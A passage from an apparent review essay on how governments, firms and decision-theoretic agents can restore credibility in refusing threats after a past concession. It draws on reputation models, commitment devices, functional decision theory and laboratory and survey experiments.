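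This makes recovery look easy, and a calculating government can exploit that. A patient player in Jehiel and Samuelson's model refuses until observers trust it to keep refusing, then concedes whenever it can do so without losing that trust. The observers never notice, because they keep treating its behaviour as a fixed habit when it is timing its concessions. Real threateners would probably notice a government that always paid as soon as its record allowed. Still, a group that has seen one payment among thirty refusals would be foolish to treat that government like one that always pays.

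### Secret and ambiguous concessions

A government that pays secretly keeps the payment off its record, but the possibility of secret payments also makes the records of governments that really refuse less credible. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei 2023) analyses firms that can erase evidence of poor quality, for example by bribing customers to delete bad reviews. An honest firm always supplies high quality and never erases anything. An opportunistic firm does whatever is most profitable, and erasing a bad review costs it less than supplying good quality. Customers see the remaining reviews but can't tell how many were erased.

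Since honest and opportunistic firms can both show a spotless record, customers can judge a firm only by the length of its record. Erasing bad reviews shortens the record, so opportunistic firms tend to have shorter records, and customers distrust firms with short ones. An opportunistic firm will supply quality only if its rewards rise quickly with each good review, since otherwise it would do better to cheat and erase the bad reviews. But when honest firms live for a long time and usually have very long records, a few good reviews barely change what customers think of a firm. Pei shows that if a firm's lifespan is long enough, building a reputation from the start is worth almost nothing to it, even if only a small fraction of firms are opportunistic.

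A government that has stopped paying is like the honest firm with a short record. Observers can't tell from two years of apparent refusals whether it has really refused or has paid through intermediaries. The parallel is imperfect because a government can hide a ransom more easily than it can hide the kidnapping. Other groups may suspect a payment whenever a hostage comes home unharmed.

Under ambiguity, unlike secrecy, groups receive a report of what the government did, but the report is unreliable. Suppose groups hear that the government paid in 80% of cases where it did and 10% of cases where it refused, and that a yielding government refuses half the time. The probability of a report of payment is then 10% for a resolute government and 45% for a yielding one, so the report divides the odds that the government is resolute by 4.5 instead of cutting them to zero. The same noise makes refusals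 less convincing. A report of refusal multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.55, or about 1.6, whereas a refusal that everyone could verify would double them. The government therefore needs four reports of refusal to make up for one report of payment.

A yielding government can't benefit from this ambiguity forever. According to Mailath and Samuelson, whose work with Cripps established the result, if a player's type is fixed and it is not committed, observers who receive an unlimited supply of noisy signals will almost surely learn this eventually. Suppose instead that a yielding government's reputation settled above zero. Observers with endless evidence would distinguish it from a committed government unless both behaved alike, so they would have to expect the yielding government to refuse every time. They would then attribute any single report of a payment to bad information. The government would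 eventually realise that it could pay without consequences and would start paying, which contradicts the observers' expectation.

A lucky run of reports may restore a declining reputation for a while, though such runs become less and less likely. The result assumes that every round produces a signal. When threats stop, the signals stop too, so a yielding government's reputation would erode only while groups kept testing it. But if a government really has become resolute and refuses every time, observers must eventually come to expect refusal, provided the reports have some accuracy.

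Evidence about a government's type can also come from outside its record, for instance from leaks about what its ministers think. In *Reputation and exogenous private learning*, Wiseman (2009) gave the rivals in the chain-store game a stream of noisy signals of this kind, which would fully reveal the incumbent's type in the long run. If the signals are noisy enough, a patient weak incumbent still gets a higher payoff in every equilibrium than the lowest payoff its rivals could force on it.

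### Short memories and the temptation to spend

Groups may not know about a payment made long ago. In the simplest model of this kind, which Mailath and Samuelson adapt from work by Liu, each customer sees only what the firm did in the previous round, so a single round of high effort hides any earlier lapse. A firm that isn't committed cheats whenever its last action was good. After cheating, it randomizes each round between cheating again and restoring its reputation. Liu and Skrzypacz extended the idea to customers who see the last K rounds. A firm that has cheated then needs K good rounds in a row to clear its record, and it cheats again as soon as it has done so.

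With these cycles, a very patient firm earns almost as much as a firm that could commit itself, whatever has happened so far, provided K is large enough. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for customers who see how often the seller took each action in the last K rounds but not in what order. A single lapse in those rounds proves that the seller isn't committed, but a patient seller can still secure high returns from building a reputation, however short the customers' memory is.

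Customers, however, can work out how an uncommitted seller will behave once it has a clean record. In *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (Pei 2022), each customer sees the seller's last few actions and whether the previous customer trusted the seller. If customers think commitment is unlikely enough, there are equilibria in which even a patient seller gains nothing from its reputation. Customers fear that a seller with a good record will cheat, and expect good conduct from one that has just lost its reputation and wants it back. They therefore withhold trust even when they have seen no lapse, and mostly copy the previous customer.

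In the equilibrium that Pei constructs, a seller that has just supplied high quality to a distrustful customer wins the next customer's trust with probability c × (1 − δ)/δ. Here c is the cost of supplying high quality when nobody trusts the seller, and δ is the weight the seller puts on the next round. With c = 1 and δ = 0.99, the probability is about 1%, so the seller waits 99 rounds on average. With δ = 0.999, it waits 999. Patience doesn't help the seller because the wait grows in exact proportion to it. For a government, the equivalent would be groups that keep kidnapping its citizens mainly because other groups still do, whatever the government did in the last few cases. Pei proves that such equilibria exist but doesn't show that they are likely.

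Pei also shows that customers have no such fear if they can see the seller's entire history. A seller then loses its reputation for good the first time it cheats, so it can't plan to cheat now and recover later. The possibility of recovery gives a yielding government a reason to refuse threats after a concession, but it also makes the next concession less damaging, and threateners who understand this will discount its refusals. In the five-refusal example, a yielding government that reached 0.825 would concede to the very next threat, so it is most likely to give in when its record is best.

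If memories fade too quickly, refusing may not be worthwhile. Sperisen (2015), in *Essays on Reputation and Repeated Games*, modelled word of mouth by assuming that newcomers hear about the last round with probability λ, the one before with probability λ², and so on. When λ is low enough, the long-lived player ignores its reputation and does what is best in the short term, which in the chain-store game means conceding. λ doesn't have to be especially low for this to happen. In Sperisen's main example, a patient car mechanic ignores reputation if every two customers tell, on average, one future customer. In the chain-store game, however, permanent conceding is not an equilibrium if every rival is sure to see the previous round, because a single refusal would convince the next rival that the incumbent was tough. A government that hopes people will forget its payment therefore also needs them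 to hear about its refusals.

### Whether rebuilding is worth the cost

A government that has conceded to threats may decide to live with its bad reputation. *The Reputation Trap* (Levine, 2021) describes how two firms with the same costs and patience can behave in opposite ways because of something that happened long ago. The firm with a good reputation works to keep it, while the firm with a bad one doesn't try to improve because it has so few customers that hardly anyone would notice.

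In Levine's model, a firm gains 1 in each round that customers trust it, and honest behaviour costs it c. People always learn how the firm treated a customer who trusted it, but if customers stay away, people learn how it behaved only with probability π. With discount factor δ, keeping a good reputation is worthwhile if c is below δ, but rebuilding a bad one is worthwhile only if c is below δπ/(1 − δ + δπ). If δ = 0.9 and π = 0.1, these limits are 0.9 and about 0.47. A firm whose cost lies between them will maintain a good reputation but never rebuild a bad one, and for costs between about 0.5 and 0.9 this trap is the only equilibrium. Raising π to 1 makes the two limits equal and removes the trap.

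The most important difference with threats is that a bad reputation, which drives customers away from a firm, attracts threats to a government and so gives it more chances to refuse. Refusing also stops hurting the government once groups leave it alone, while a firm has to keep supplying quality. A trap like Levine's therefore seems less likely for a target of threats, unless its refusals go unnoticed. That could happen to a company whose payments leak to the press while its refusals stay private.

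Levine notes that there is no trap if a firm chooses its effort after seeing that a customer has trusted it, because a firm that would protect a good name will then make the effort. A government can't escape the trap this way, because a group that expects it to refuse makes no threat and so gives it no chance to refuse.

A target may also not survive long enough to benefit from a rebuilt reputation. Luo (2024), in *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit*, studied games in which the players' actions affect the chance that the game ends for good, and found that this risk can make reputation useless even to a very patient player whose actions everyone sees. If each refusal carried a 20% risk of destroying a company, because the attackers publish its data or its systems stay down, only about a third of companies would survive the five refusals in the earlier example. In Luo's version of the chain-store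 game, giving way may also end the game, as when a successful rival drives the incumbent out. Reputation then protects the incumbent fully if rivals with the same beliefs always act the same way, but without that condition it may secure no more than the worst outcome its rivals could impose.

An agent that has rebuilt its reputation won't inevitably use it up, either. Mailath and Samuelson describe an earlier model of theirs in which a firm is either normal or inept, and an inept firm can't make a high effort. A normal firm wants to show that it isn't inept, and no customer expects perfection. Since an inept newcomer may take over at any time, customers never become certain that the firm is normal, so each good result still raises what they will pay. If high effort costs little enough, there is an equilibrium in which the normal firm always makes it, however good its reputation already is.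 Similarly, a government would need to show that it is able to refuse threats. If the groups that might threaten it differ in how certain of this they must be before they stay away, each refusal would deter a few more of them, and each payment would bring a few back. The government would then have a reason to keep refusing after its reputation had recovered, provided that refusing didn't do it too much harm.

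## Changing the agent by law, delegation or self-modification

A target that rebuilds its reputation by refusing suffers harm each time, and observers may need to see many refusals before they believe it. Instead, the target can change what it is able or wants to do, so that its record no longer shows how it will act. For example, a government that paid when its ministers were free to pay hasn't shown what it will do once a law stops them.

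Suppose everyone is certain that a government pays whenever it is free to. Let d be the probability a group assigns to some commitment device preventing payment. The chance of refusal q then equals d, so a threat stops being worthwhile once d reaches b, the share of the ransom left after costs. The government only has to persuade others that the device exists and will hold, not that its character has improved. A government that broke its last pledge may still find this difficult.

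### Binding oneself

Schelling observed that true claims are easier to prove than false ones, so a bargainer who wants others to believe something should try to make it true. Suppose a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants the seller to think the buyer will pay no more than $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Any higher price would now cost the buyer more than $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to the buyer. A seller who sees the contract has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

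Ellsberg listed four ways to make a costly threat plausible: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up a forfeit, leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, and seeming irrational. He was writing about threateners, but a target that vows to refuse has the same problem, because refusing hurts the target too. After a concession, the first two methods look more promising than the other two, since a target that has already paid to avoid harm will struggle to seem irrationally stubborn.

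### Penalties, delegates and locks

| Device | What threateners can see | How it can come undone |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for paying | The contract or law, but not whether anyone will enforce it | Whoever would enforce it agrees not to, or the target pays secretly |
| Delegate with other incentives | Who handles the demand and what that person stands to lose | The target takes the case back or changes the delegate's instructions |
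| Removal of the means to pay | The lock itself, or a failed attempt to collect | The target restores the means, or somebody else pays |

A penalty for conceding works only if nobody can cancel it cheaply. Suppose a company would lose $3 million by refusing a $1 million ransom. It posts a $5 million bond with a charity, which keeps the money if the company ever pays. Paying would now cost $6 million, so the company should refuse. But the charity gets nothing from a refusal, so it might release the company for $100,000, and paying would then cost only $1.1 million. Schelling called such a forfeit a "transfer cost" rather than a "real cost" because the parties can bargain it away if they all get together. Bets with many scattered people would be harder to cancel, as would a contract with a firm whose business depends on never renegotiating. A criminal ban on ransoms leaves no counterparty to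 buy out, though prosecutors may be reluctant to charge a hostage's parents.

A delegate can help if nobody can change its instructions in time. In Schelling's example, American negotiators have a firm position if a law restricts them and Congress clearly won't reconvene soon enough to amend it. A delegate with different incentives can help too. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a driver can, because it has a reputation to protect in later accidents. A delegate also brings its own record, which is an advantage for a target that has already paid. But a delegate makes matters worse if it earns more by reaching an agreement than by getting good terms, as Schelling notes some agents do. An example would be a negotiator who earned a fee for each hostage freed.

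Removing the means to pay depends least on anyone's resolve when a threat arrives. Schelling mentions time locks on bank vaults and trucks with signs saying that the driver can't control the alarm and locks. For kidnappings, Schelling suggested a law that would immediately confine a victim's friends and relatives, leaving the kidnapper nobody to ask for money, but acknowledged that it was perhaps impractical. Even a completely effective restriction stops only the party it covers from paying. If a government can't pay, a kidnapper may still hope that the hostage's employer will.

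### When threateners misread the device

An agent can easily announce a commitment it hasn't made. Schelling warned that a commitment needlessly sacrifices flexibility unless the other side can see and understand it, and Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that even a little doubt may make a commitment useless.

One model modifies Kreps and Wilson's chain-store game by replacing the player that is resolute by nature with one that has access to a commitment mechanism. Applied to threats, this means groups see a small chance, below b, that the government has such a mechanism. A government that has one chooses at the start which groups it will refuse and which it will pay, and can't depart from that plan later. A government without one can announce any plan but doesn't have to follow it. Groups learn the plan from a signal that is almost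 always accurate but could mistakenly show any other plan.

In the only equilibrium Adolph and Wolfstetter find, every group makes a threat and the government always pays, as in Selten's paradox. They prove this by considering the last group that a committed government plans to refuse. A government without the mechanism would pay this group, because all the later groups will threaten it anyway. But that government would have copied every earlier refusal in the plan to deter groups, so the group can't learn from those refusals which kind of government it faces. It can't learn this from the announcement either, because a government loses nothing by announcing a plan and both kinds announce the same one.

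The group therefore still thinks that the government probably has no mechanism, and makes its threat. A committed government has to refuse and suffer the harm, so it would have done better to plan to pay this group. If it plans to do so, the previous group becomes the last one it plans to refuse, and the same argument applies to each earlier group, back to the first.

Accurate signals don't help the committed government, because groups think they know which plan it would choose and dismiss any signal of a different plan as a mistake. If the chance that the government has a mechanism is 1/10 and b is 1/2, the proof covers every error rate above zero and below 10%. The proof extends a 1995 result by Bagwell, who found that in games without hidden types, a commitment has no value if others observe it imperfectly.

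This is a serious problem for a government that has paid before, since groups will probably doubt that it has bound itself. But the result depends on strong assumptions. Adolph and Wolfstetter exclude plans that include random choices, and they acknowledge that in Bagwell's game such plans create another equilibrium in which commitment keeps its value. They also assume that a government with no commitment mechanism can announce a commitment as convincingly as one that has it.

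A government can avoid the second assumption by choosing a device that is hard to fake. Suppose groups think there is a 10% chance that a government has bound itself, and that a bound government shows them evidence of this 95% of the time. If an unbound government could produce the same evidence equally often, the groups would learn nothing from it. If an unbound government could produce it only 1% of the time, the evidence would raise their estimate from 10% to 91%. A published law or a contract registered with a court might meet this standard, while a minister's assurance that secret instructions exist would not.

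A commitment device is less helpful if it costs every government the same, because a yielding government will buy it whenever the deterrence is worth the price, and may still concede when threatened. A device works better if only governments that concede bear the cost. A bond that is forfeited on concession does this, because a government that always refuses never loses the money. If the bond is large enough and nobody can cancel it, both types of government will refuse, so groups don't need to know which type posted it.

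### Refusal as a policy

Some philosophers and AI researchers think a rational agent could refuse threats without any external device. According to causal decision theory, the standard view among academics, an agent should choose the act with the best consequences from now on. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed that an agent should instead ask which output of its decision procedure would have the best results, taking into account that others may have predicted it. Levinstein and Soares (2020) defended the same theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in the *Journal of Philosophy*.

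The two theories disagree about a case that Yudkowsky and Soares call the Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has written a program that will publish information, costing her and her victim $1 million each, unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, even she can't stop it. She predicts the victim's behaviour perfectly and runs the program only if she predicts payment.

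A causal decision theorist who receives the blackmail letter pays, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1 million. The blackmailer foresees this and runs the program. A functional decision theorist reasons that the blackmailer will run the program only if she predicts that its decision procedure leads to payment. It therefore refuses to pay, even after receiving the letter, and a blackmailer who can predict this doesn't run the program.

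Functional decision theory doesn't recommend refusing every threat. Suppose the blackmailer mistakenly runs the program against 0.09% of victims who would refuse. Refusing then costs $900 on average, while paying costs $1,000 because she always blackmails people who would pay. At any error rate above 0.1%, paying is cheaper, and the theory recommends it. In general, an agent facing this kind of blackmailer should refuse if the error rate multiplied by the harm is less than the demand. The resolute type in the chain-store models, by contrast, refuses whatever the odds.

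Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe the underlying idea as policy selection. The agent chooses the best rule for responding to anything it might observe, then applies that rule to what it does observe. In their example, a researcher who has read the code of a stock-trading AI can release a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the AI will pay. Causal decision theory recommends building an AI that refuses, but recommends that the AI pay once the virus is out. The same time inconsistency leads a government to abandon its pledge after a kidnapping. An agent avoids it by following the rule it would have chosen beforehand.

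Yudkowsky and Soares say that agents who follow functional decision theory don't need costly precommitments, because they already act as they would have committed themselves to act. That may enable an agent to keep a resolution, but it still has to convince others that it will. A cabinet can't easily prove to a kidnapper that it follows functional decision theory, and if it paid a ransom two years ago, the kidnapper has some evidence that it doesn't.

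### Rewriting the agent after a concession

A causal decision theorist can recognise that it would be better off as an agent that refuses threats, and it would rewrite its own code to become one if it could do so before anyone examined it. But Soares and Fallenstein argue that the new agent would still give in to some threats. When choosing a rewrite, a causal decision theorist considers only what the rewrite can cause. The rewrite can affect predictions that people make by examining the new code, but not predictions that they make from the old code. It therefore designs a successor that refuses threats based on predictions from the new code but gives in to those based on predictions from the old code.

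Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the moment of the rewrite as having "magical significance" for the successor, which passes the same cut-off on to any agents it later creates. Whether a threat works depends on the information behind it, not when it arrives, so someone who stole the old code can exploit it years later.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with the Retro Blackmail problem. The researcher already has the AI's original code, and the AI gets a chance to rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. A causal decision theorist reasons that nothing it does now can change what the researcher predicts from the old code. If the virus is coming anyway, being able to pay $100 million is better than losing $150 million, so it declines to become an agent that refuses to pay. Depending on how it models the situation, it might even pay $49 million to avoid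 the change. Soares and Fallenstein want an agent to reason instead that the researcher is using the old code to predict this decision, so if the agent decides to rewrite itself, the researcher will have predicted that and won't release the virus.

Suppose a causal decision theorist paid an extortionist in March and rewrote its own code in June. In July, three others consider threatening it. The first reads the new code, sees that the agent would refuse, and makes no threat. The second copied the old code in March and has seen nothing since. It can work out how the agent will have rewritten itself, including that the new code still pays anyone relying on the old code, so it makes a threat and gets paid. The third has never seen any code and knows only that the agent paid in March.

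The rewrite can't change the stolen code or the March payment. If the third extortionist relies only on the payment, the agent's new policy can't prevent the threat, and the agent will pay unless it expects a refusal to deter others later. The rewrite therefore seems to leave the agent exposed to the threateners its past concession attracts.

The agent can close this gap by making sure threateners see the new code before they decide, because their decisions will then depend on it. It should therefore publish the code, but an extortionist may do better not to look at it. Schelling described a similar advantage in bargaining, where a party known to be unreachable can't be deterred by the other side's commitment.

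Adopting functional decision theory in June might not solve the problem either. The argument for refusing in the Retro Blackmail problem assumes that the old code and the present agent reach their decisions in the same way. If the agent paid in March because it was then a causal decision theorist, its new reasoning doesn't determine what the old code would do.

### The critics

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) raises a related objection. People can predict an agent's actions without running anything like its decision procedure, for example from its nationality or past behavior. MacAskill argues that functional decision theory, on its most natural reading, treats such predictions as mere statistical correlations and gives the same advice as causal decision theory. If so, the theory offers little protection against a blackmailer who relies on a record of past payments.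 Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that these predictions also depend on the decision procedure, but they acknowledge that working out such dependencies is "perhaps the largest open problem" for their theory.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects to the recommendation itself. Suppose you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you are certain that nothing like this will ever happen to you again. Functional decision theory can recommend refusing because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice "insane", since you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. MacAskill gives a more extreme case, in which a very reliable predictor has made a rare mistake and the theory recommends that an agent burn to death rather than pay $100 to save itself.

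Yudkowsky and Soares respond that their agents do better overall. Schwarz replies that this depends on the comparison. Among agents that have received a blackmail letter, those that pay do better. Over a lifetime, agents that others know will refuse may do better because they receive fewer letters. The critics have a strong case that paying is rational for someone who already holds the letter, but a threatener deciding whether to send one cares only whether the recipient will pay, not whether paying is rational. Both sides accept that an agent can benefit if others know in advance that it will refuse.

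Schwarz suggests another way to build such an agent, by changing its values while keeping causal decision theory. Someone proud or vengeful enough would rather suffer exposure than submit to a blackmailer, so refusing is their best choice even after the letter arrives. The change in values turns a yielding type into a resolute one. Surrogate goals, another proposal for AI systems, would instead redirect threats towards something that matters less. An agent that has already paid would also have to show that its pride is new, since its record suggests that it had none.

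### When threateners can inspect the agent

A past payment is evidence about how a target makes decisions. If threateners can examine the decision procedure directly and see that it will refuse, they learn nothing more from the payment. The permanent loss of reputation in Kreps and Wilson's model need not apply, because threateners can be certain that the old agent was yielding and still be unsure about its replacement.

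Even imperfect inspection can be much more informative than a record. Suppose an inspector correctly identifies 95% of agents that will refuse and 95% of those that will yield. A favourable report then multiplies the odds that an agent will refuse by 19. In the models of reputation recovery, an agent with a very poor reputation would need about four refusals to match that when b is 0.5, and about thirteen when b is 0.8. If observers give an agent a 10% chance of refusing, one favourable report raises that to 68%, enough to deter groups with b at 0.5 but not those with b at 0.8. A second favourable report with independent errors raises it to 98%. Unlike the announcements in Adolph and Wolfstetter's model, these reports are informative because a yielding agent can't produce them at will.

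Inspection is bad for an agent that hasn't changed, because threateners who read its code can see when it will pay. It can't deter them by refusing for show, and they can tailor their demands to any exceptions in its policy. If it refuses demands above $10,000 but pays smaller ones, they will ask for $9,999.

Threateners also need to know that the code they inspect will still determine the response when their demand arrives. An agent that rewrote itself to refuse might be able to change itself back. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a functional decision theorist holding a blackmail letter would not want to become an agent that pays, because it would expect that disposition to attract more blackmail. But its owner might pay on its behalf, so an extortionist who believes the agent will refuse may still send the demand to the owner.

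## Experiments with people playing threat and reputation games

The reputation models assume that threateners work out what a target would gain by refusing and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Experimenters have tested whether people behave this way by having volunteers, mostly students, play the games for money.

An early test used loans instead of threats. In *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, Camerer and Weigelt (1988) had lenders decide whether to lend to a borrower, who could then repay or keep the money. Most borrowers earned more by keeping it, but lenders knew that a small share earned more by repaying. The first group resembles targets of threats who do better by conceding. In theory, these borrowers should repay early in the eight-round game to look trustworthy, then default more and more often towards the end. After playing the game many times,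 people did roughly this, but borrowers repaid more often, and until later in the game, than predicted. The theory fits if lenders believed there was an extra 17% chance, beyond what they had been told, that a borrower would prefer to repay, which Camerer and Weigelt called a "homemade" prior.

The 17% figure does not seem to hold for people in general. Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, got similar results with the same payoffs, but when they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour moved in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts. The homemade prior they estimated from their own data also differed from 17%.

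Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, tested the chain-store game with one monopolist facing eight rivals in turn. Many monopolists fought the early rivals even though giving way would have earned them more in the short run. This happened even in sessions where the experimenters had created no strong monopolists for them to imitate. The players seem to have already had doubts about one another, as Kreps and Wilson's model requires, although Jung and colleagues rejected several of that model's specific predictions.

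### Refusing the first threat

Tingley and Walter (2011), in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, gave the same game to Princeton students. Some played threateners and others played targets, under neutral labels. One in three targets was resolute, and threateners knew this proportion but not which targets were resolute. A yielding target earned 300 points when left alone, 160 when it conceded and 70 when it refused. Each target met either four or eight threateners, who could see how it had answered earlier threats, and everyone played the whole series four times. The stakes were small, since points were worth $2 per 4,000 and a yielding target therefore lost only 4.5 cents by refusing a threat instead of conceding.

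On the scale used for the models, these payoffs make a, the value of being left alone, 140/90, or about 1.56. In the later rounds, threateners facing a target that has never conceded should therefore stay away with probability 1/a, or 64%, and go ahead with probability 36%. In the first three rounds of the eight-round game, they should always stay away from such a target.

Most of the first threateners made threats, so the long initial period without threats that Kreps and Wilson's model predicts did not occur. Most yielding targets conceded to these early threats. From about the third round, threats against targets that had never conceded fell towards the predicted level. Reputations deterred threateners, but only after they had seen some refusals.

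Experience helped targets more than threateners. Yielding targets refused the first threat more often each time they replayed the series, but in the fourth series, those facing eight threateners still conceded to the first about half the time. First-round threats hardly changed. One student wrote that refusing at the start worked but "took a while to figure out". Others advised taking the 160 points every time, and nearly half the targets never tried to build a reputation. Those who refused were probably thinking of later rounds, because when other students played a single round, yielding targets refused only 8% of the time.

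People also responded poorly to changes in incentives. Brandts and Figueras (1997) had already varied the number of rounds in *An Exploration of Reputation Formation in Experimental Games*. Tingley and Walter did so because refusing should be more worthwhile in a longer series, but targets facing eight threateners were 24 percentage points less likely to refuse the first than targets facing four. A government that now has more to gain from refusing than when it paid can't count on kidnappers to work this out, and will probably have to show them.

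### After a concession

A second experiment gives the best figures on what happens to a target that has conceded. Tingley and Walter (2011), in *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, had students play the eight-threatener game five times. The students then played it again, but this time the target had to tell each threatener privately whether it would refuse. In 91% of cases, the target promised to refuse. The table gives the share of threateners who went ahead.

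| What the threatener knew | No messages | After a promise to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| First round, no record | 83% | 38% |
| Second round, target refused the first threat | 26% | 12% |
| Second round, nobody threatened in the first | 100% | 52% |
| Later rounds, target had already conceded | 95% | 85% |

Without messages, a single refusal reduced the threat rate to 26%, while a concession at any point left it at 95%, close to the theoretical prediction of 100%.

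The threateners had good reason to treat a concession as nearly conclusive evidence that a target was the yielding type. Yielding targets conceded to about 46% of threats and resolute ones to fewer than 1%. One target in three was resolute, so the odds that a target was resolute were 1 to 2 before any evidence. A concession was at least 46 times as likely from a yielding target, which lowers those odds to at most 1 to 92, a probability of about 1%. The target also could not have changed since conceding, because the experimenters fixed each target's type for the whole series. The 95% figure therefore measures how people treat a past concession when the agent certainly hasn't changed. It is weak evidence of how they would treat a government that has since passed a law or replaced its ministers.

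Conceding was also worse for yielding targets over several rounds. A yielding target that conceded once and kept conceding could expect about 167 points a round (95% × 160 + 5% × 300). One that had refused the first threat, and would refuse again, could expect about 240 in the second round (26% × 70 + 74% × 300). At that rate, two later rounds more than made up for the 90 points lost by refusing the first threat. In the first Princeton experiment, yielding targets who refused at the start did earn more in later rounds than those who conceded, though part of the gap may reflect differences between the players, since people who conceded early tended to keep conceding.

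### Whether later refusals help

Tingley and Walter's figures can't show whether a target that conceded and then refused would have regained some deterrence. After a concession, yielding targets in the games without messages refused less than 3% of the time, so threateners almost never saw a refusal follow a concession. The players had apparently accepted the models' conclusion that a target has nothing left to protect after conceding, and their continued concessions made that conclusion true.

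*Does Informational Equivalence Preserve Strategic Behavior?* (Duman, 2020) reports an experiment on Trockel's version of the chain-store game, in which the chain decides its response in advance. Students at two Turkish universities played the game over twenty rounds, and none were assigned to always fight. Of the 96 chains, eight shared the market every time and none fought every time, so rivals usually faced a chain that had done some of both.

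Rivals took account of the whole record. In Duman's regression, each additional fight that a rival could see lowered its odds of entering by 21%, with the round number held constant, while each additional round raised them by 16%. The regression also held constant the number of rounds in which rivals couldn't tell what the chain had chosen. With that number and the number of visible fights fixed, an extra round can only mean an extra concession, so a concession raised the odds of entry by about 16%. A fight also adds a round, so it multiplied the odds by 1.16 × 0.79, or about 0.92. Two fights therefore roughly cancelled one concession. This estimate is rough because the round number also captures the approaching end of the game, which itself gives rivals a reason to enter.

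Duman's rivals behaved more like the observers in Jehiel and Samuelson's model, who tally refusals and concessions, than like observers for whom a concession permanently reduces a target's reputation to zero. The Princeton results most likely differ because Tingley and Walter told their threateners that some targets would always do better by refusing, so a concession ruled a target out of that group. Duman's rivals had no such group in mind, so they treated a concession as one piece of evidence among several. Duman's setting is more realistic in this respect, because nobody tells real threateners that governments come in two fixed kinds.

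Even there, some 40% of rivals entered at every opportunity, regardless of the chain's record. When Duman doubled what a fighting chain earned if its rival stayed out, the chains fought more often, but entry did not fall significantly.

A single persistent threatener may be harder to convince than a series of strangers, although in theory it makes no difference which a target faces. Bolton, Ockenfels and Ebeling (2011), in *Information value and externalities in reputation building*, found that long-run opponents challenged reputation builders significantly more than one-time opponents did, in both chain-store and buyer-seller games. This is probably because testing a target produces information that a returning opponent can use later, whereas a stranger's test only helps whoever comes next. An extortionist who has already collected one payment from a company therefore has more reason than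 a newcomer to test whether the company's new policy is real.

### Promising to refuse after conceding

In the last row of the table, a target that has conceded says it will refuse next time, which is the closest these experiments come to testing a new policy. Threats fell from 95% to 85%, but a difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.25). Tingley and Walter calculated this p-value after allowing for the fact that the 327 decisions came from only 13 people, and one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. The drop looks meaningful only if each decision is counted as separate evidence.

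By contrast, a promise from a target with no record cut first-round threats from 83% to 38%, a statistically solid result. Promises seem to matter when threateners have no record to judge by. However, everyone played without messages first, so some of the drop could come from practice. Tingley and Walter doubt this, because behaviour had changed little over the earlier repetitions.

The promises also affected the people who made them. With messages, yielding targets who had already conceded refused 17% of the time, up from less than 3%. This comparison rests on only eight people but survives the same statistical correction. They refused even though it still lost them 90 points and no later threatener would have known if they had broken their word. Tingley and Walter suggest that some players dislike lying or want to be consistent. Anger is another possible explanation. *Credible Threats*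 (2025) considers a game in which one player can share money or grab it, and the other can accept the grab and keep 3 or punish it and leave both with nothing. A purely selfish victim accepts the grab whatever it said beforehand, but one whose clear warning was ignored may be annoyed enough to punish.

Even so, a 17% chance of refusal deters only threateners whose costs are at least 83% of what they hope to collect, so those who ignored these promises were mostly right to do so.

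It was harder for targets in this test to be believed than it would be for a government announcing a policy. Each message went to one threatener, applied to one round and left no record. A target that breaks a public policy loses credibility with everyone who might threaten it later, but none of these experiments let a target that had conceded make a public promise, post a bond or hand the decision to somebody else. The small stakes could also distort the results in either direction. Students lost only a few cents if they tested a target and failed, which made testing attractive. But targets also lost only a few cents by refusing, which made refusal easier than it would be for a real target that might lose a hostage.

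### Judging resolve with more to go on

Threateners in laboratory games know little about the target besides its record, while real ones also know how strong it is, what it has at stake and who is in charge. Survey experiments can vary all of these at once. *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo, 2019) used a conjoint design, in which people read descriptions of countries whose features vary at random, so that researchers can measure the effect of each feature separately. Members of the American public judged a country's resolve largely by its capabilities, its stakes, the signals it sent and its past actions. They also thought democracies less resolved than autocracies.

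Past behaviour is therefore one of several things people consider, and a country that once backed down could recover some of its lost credibility by sending a costly signal or by having more at stake. However, the respondents risked nothing by misjudging, and presumably few of them had ever had to decide whether to threaten anyone. Kertzer and colleagues repeated part of the work with elite decision makers, who agreed with the public about costly signals and about democracies. This doesn't show that experienced decision makers give a past retreat the same weight as the public does.

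Observers can also attribute past behavior to a leader, which matters when a government has changed hands since it paid. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth (2018), in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, found that a leader's personal reputation counts for more when the leader has more influence over decisions. If the same holds for ransoms, replacing a minister would make a no-concession policy more credible only if kidnappers believed the minister had decided whether to pay.

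New leaders inherit some of their state's reputation, though. *How Contextual Factors Influence Leader-Specific Reputations* reports a survey experiment that varied what a leader's predecessor had done, along with other circumstances. The state's reputation and its interest in the dispute consistently affected judgments of the new leader, but they did so in combination with what the leader went on to say and do. This leaves a successor some room to escape the state's history. *Domestic Sources of International Reputation* argues that foreign observers also draw conclusions about resolve from choices made at home. If so, a new government could show firmness before any kidnapper tests it, perhaps by holding out in a damaging domestic dispute.

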